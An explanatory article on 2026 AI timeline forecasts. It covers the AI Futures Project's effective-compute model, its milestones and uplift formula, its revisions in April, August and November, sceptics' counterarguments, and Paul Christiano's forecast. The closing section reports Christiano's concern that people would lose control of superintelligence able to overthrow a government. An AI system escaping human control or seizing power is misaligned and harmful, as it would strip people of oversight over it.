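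These figures depend on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% to 84%. The check is still useful because it showed that the scenario was moderately too fast, but it tested dates and provided little evidence about whether the methods counted as current.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has turned its forecasting into a computer model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the current version last December. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The group now forecasts several milestones, and readers often confuse them:

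- With an Automated Coder (AC), a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

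TED-AI is the closest of these to AGI, though it is a higher bar than matching an ordinary person.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, and AI ability rises with its logarithm. As AI systems become more able, they do more of the coding and research, so software efficiency improves faster and effective compute grows faster. AI reaches a milestone when effective compute reaches the level required for it.

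Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August version, translate effective compute into Epoch AI's capabilities index. They set the current level at 161 points and the current growth rate at 15 points a year. If E is effective compute, E₀ its present level and g the factor by which it now grows each year, this gives

index = 161 + 15 × log(E/E₀) / log(g).

If g were 100, for example, each tenfold increase in effective compute would be worth 7.5 points, whether it came from chips or a better recipe.

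New recipes therefore enter the model as smooth growth in software efficiency. The model doesn't separately represent whether anyone will solve continual learning. If something essential is missing, the forecaster can represent that only by raising the effective compute that a milestone requires or by adjusting the result afterwards. The group concedes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that treating training compute as one number that determines ability seems "increasingly fraught". The model also assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland thinks a more realistic treatment of data would probably make his timelines a bit longer.

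The hardest part is deciding how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The group first used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In August it added two methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group prefers the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

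A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Let U be today's uplift, V the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d the time in which U − 1 doubles. The wait is then

d × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were U = 2, V = 20 and d = 5 months. With those values, U − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. Doubling every 5 months, that takes about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

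Small changes in these guesses change the result a lot. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, though it thinks the selection of participants biased that figure downwards. Starting from 1.2 delays the result by a year, to May 2029. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months. Combining that with Kokotajlo's other guesses gives November 2027.

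### The updates of April, August and November 2026

The group revised its forecasts three times in 2026. All the August and November figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Update | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | Medians about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 16 | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | – |
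| November 10 | – | All forecasters: likely in 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

In April, the main new evidence was faster progress in coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the median forecasts for the Automated Coder, which had been late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. METR's revised tasks and newer models had led the forecasters to shorten their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which was a judgment about the capability required rather than a measurement of the rate of progress.

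The August update changed the methods more than the dates. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after finding that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This agreement is only modest evidence, because he guessed the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices. Lifland, by contrast, lengthened his forecast to allow for mistakes in the model. He gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would arrive by 2030.

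The November update was a much larger shift. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. They take this to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what you get by dividing the doubled pace by the 1.2× that would remain without AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

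They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
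| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7× speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, and several use the same staff polls or METR's estimate. If those inputs are too high, most of the dates are too early.

The February date deserves the most caution. The model had given the 1.7× speed-up less than a 4% chance, so keeping only the runs that match it selects the model's most extreme settings. Either the model or the observed speed-up may be wrong. The group looked for reasons why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's overall range of 1.3× to 3× implies a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.2× to 2.1×.

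The rows of the table also use different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, so forecasting it for 2027 is a bigger change from the August forecast than the difference in dates suggests. The group is much less sure about the step from there to TED-AI, as its wide range of 35% to 65% shows.

### What a delayed training run costs

Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pre-training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving existing models, and the new run can use a recipe that has had six more weeks of work.

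Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect, because it slows the loop in which better models speed up the search for better recipes. Lifland estimates that a sustained 14-day wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the former by about two months and the latter by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to study superintelligence and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

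These results depend on the model's assumption that recipe research is productive enough to make up for lost time. If large training runs limit progress more than they do in the model, the six-week delay could set progress back by closer to six weeks.

### Forecasters with longer timelines

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, but later decided that people were overreacting. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually think the harder step comes afterwards, when an automated AI researcher has to produce systems that excel in fields where data are slow to collect, and METR's report contains no evidence about that step. This is his best argument, and it applies far more to the group's forecast for TED-AI than to its forecast for a Superhuman AI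 Researcher.

He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments, since faster researchers can use more. He calculates, using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, that experiment compute growing at twice its trend level would speed up overall progress by 1.24×. METR's estimate already allows about 1.2× for causes other than AI, so the extra compute would substantially reduce AI's share only if other non-AI causes were also important.

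Tadepalli's third argument is that AI speeds up individual researchers less than he had previously assumed. He calculates that if it made them seven times as fast, his earlier assumption, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models, which he finds implausible. OpenAI's researchers estimated in a company survey that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3×, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The survey leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Still, it is a useful check on polls that ask people directly how many times faster they work.

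He argues that Google DeepMind's recent catch-up is also evidence against a runaway lead, because its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If better internal models were the main cause of progress, a lab with weaker ones should have fallen further behind.

Other sceptics focus on diminishing returns. Noahpinion summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

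AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much later than the AI Futures Project's. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Those two probabilities are closer than their median dates would suggest. Some of Erdil's predictions will soon be testable. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

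Recent progress has been closer to the faster forecasts, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, and AI experts also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results are a good reason not to dismiss short timelines as hype, but they are weaker evidence about AGI because the forecasts covered a period in which developers mostly extended methods that already worked.

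### Paul Christiano's November forecast

Paul Christiano has direct experience with current training methods. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he invented the method of training chatbots on human preferences, and he recently joined the company's board. He spoke as a private citizen in an interview published on November 16. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development.

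His milestone is more demanding than TED-AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him describing it as systems "much better than humans at almost everything". Anyone who gives this milestone a one in three chance should give TED-AI at least as much over the same period, so his estimate shouldn't be read simply as the low end of the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%.

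He still thinks there is a two-thirds chance that superintelligence will not arrive within the year. But he considers a one-third chance far too high, because he thinks people would probably lose control of such systems. He wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If they paused but kept adding compute, they would have to work with recipes close to today's, and a forecast for a fixed recipe would become much more relevant than one that extends the trend.
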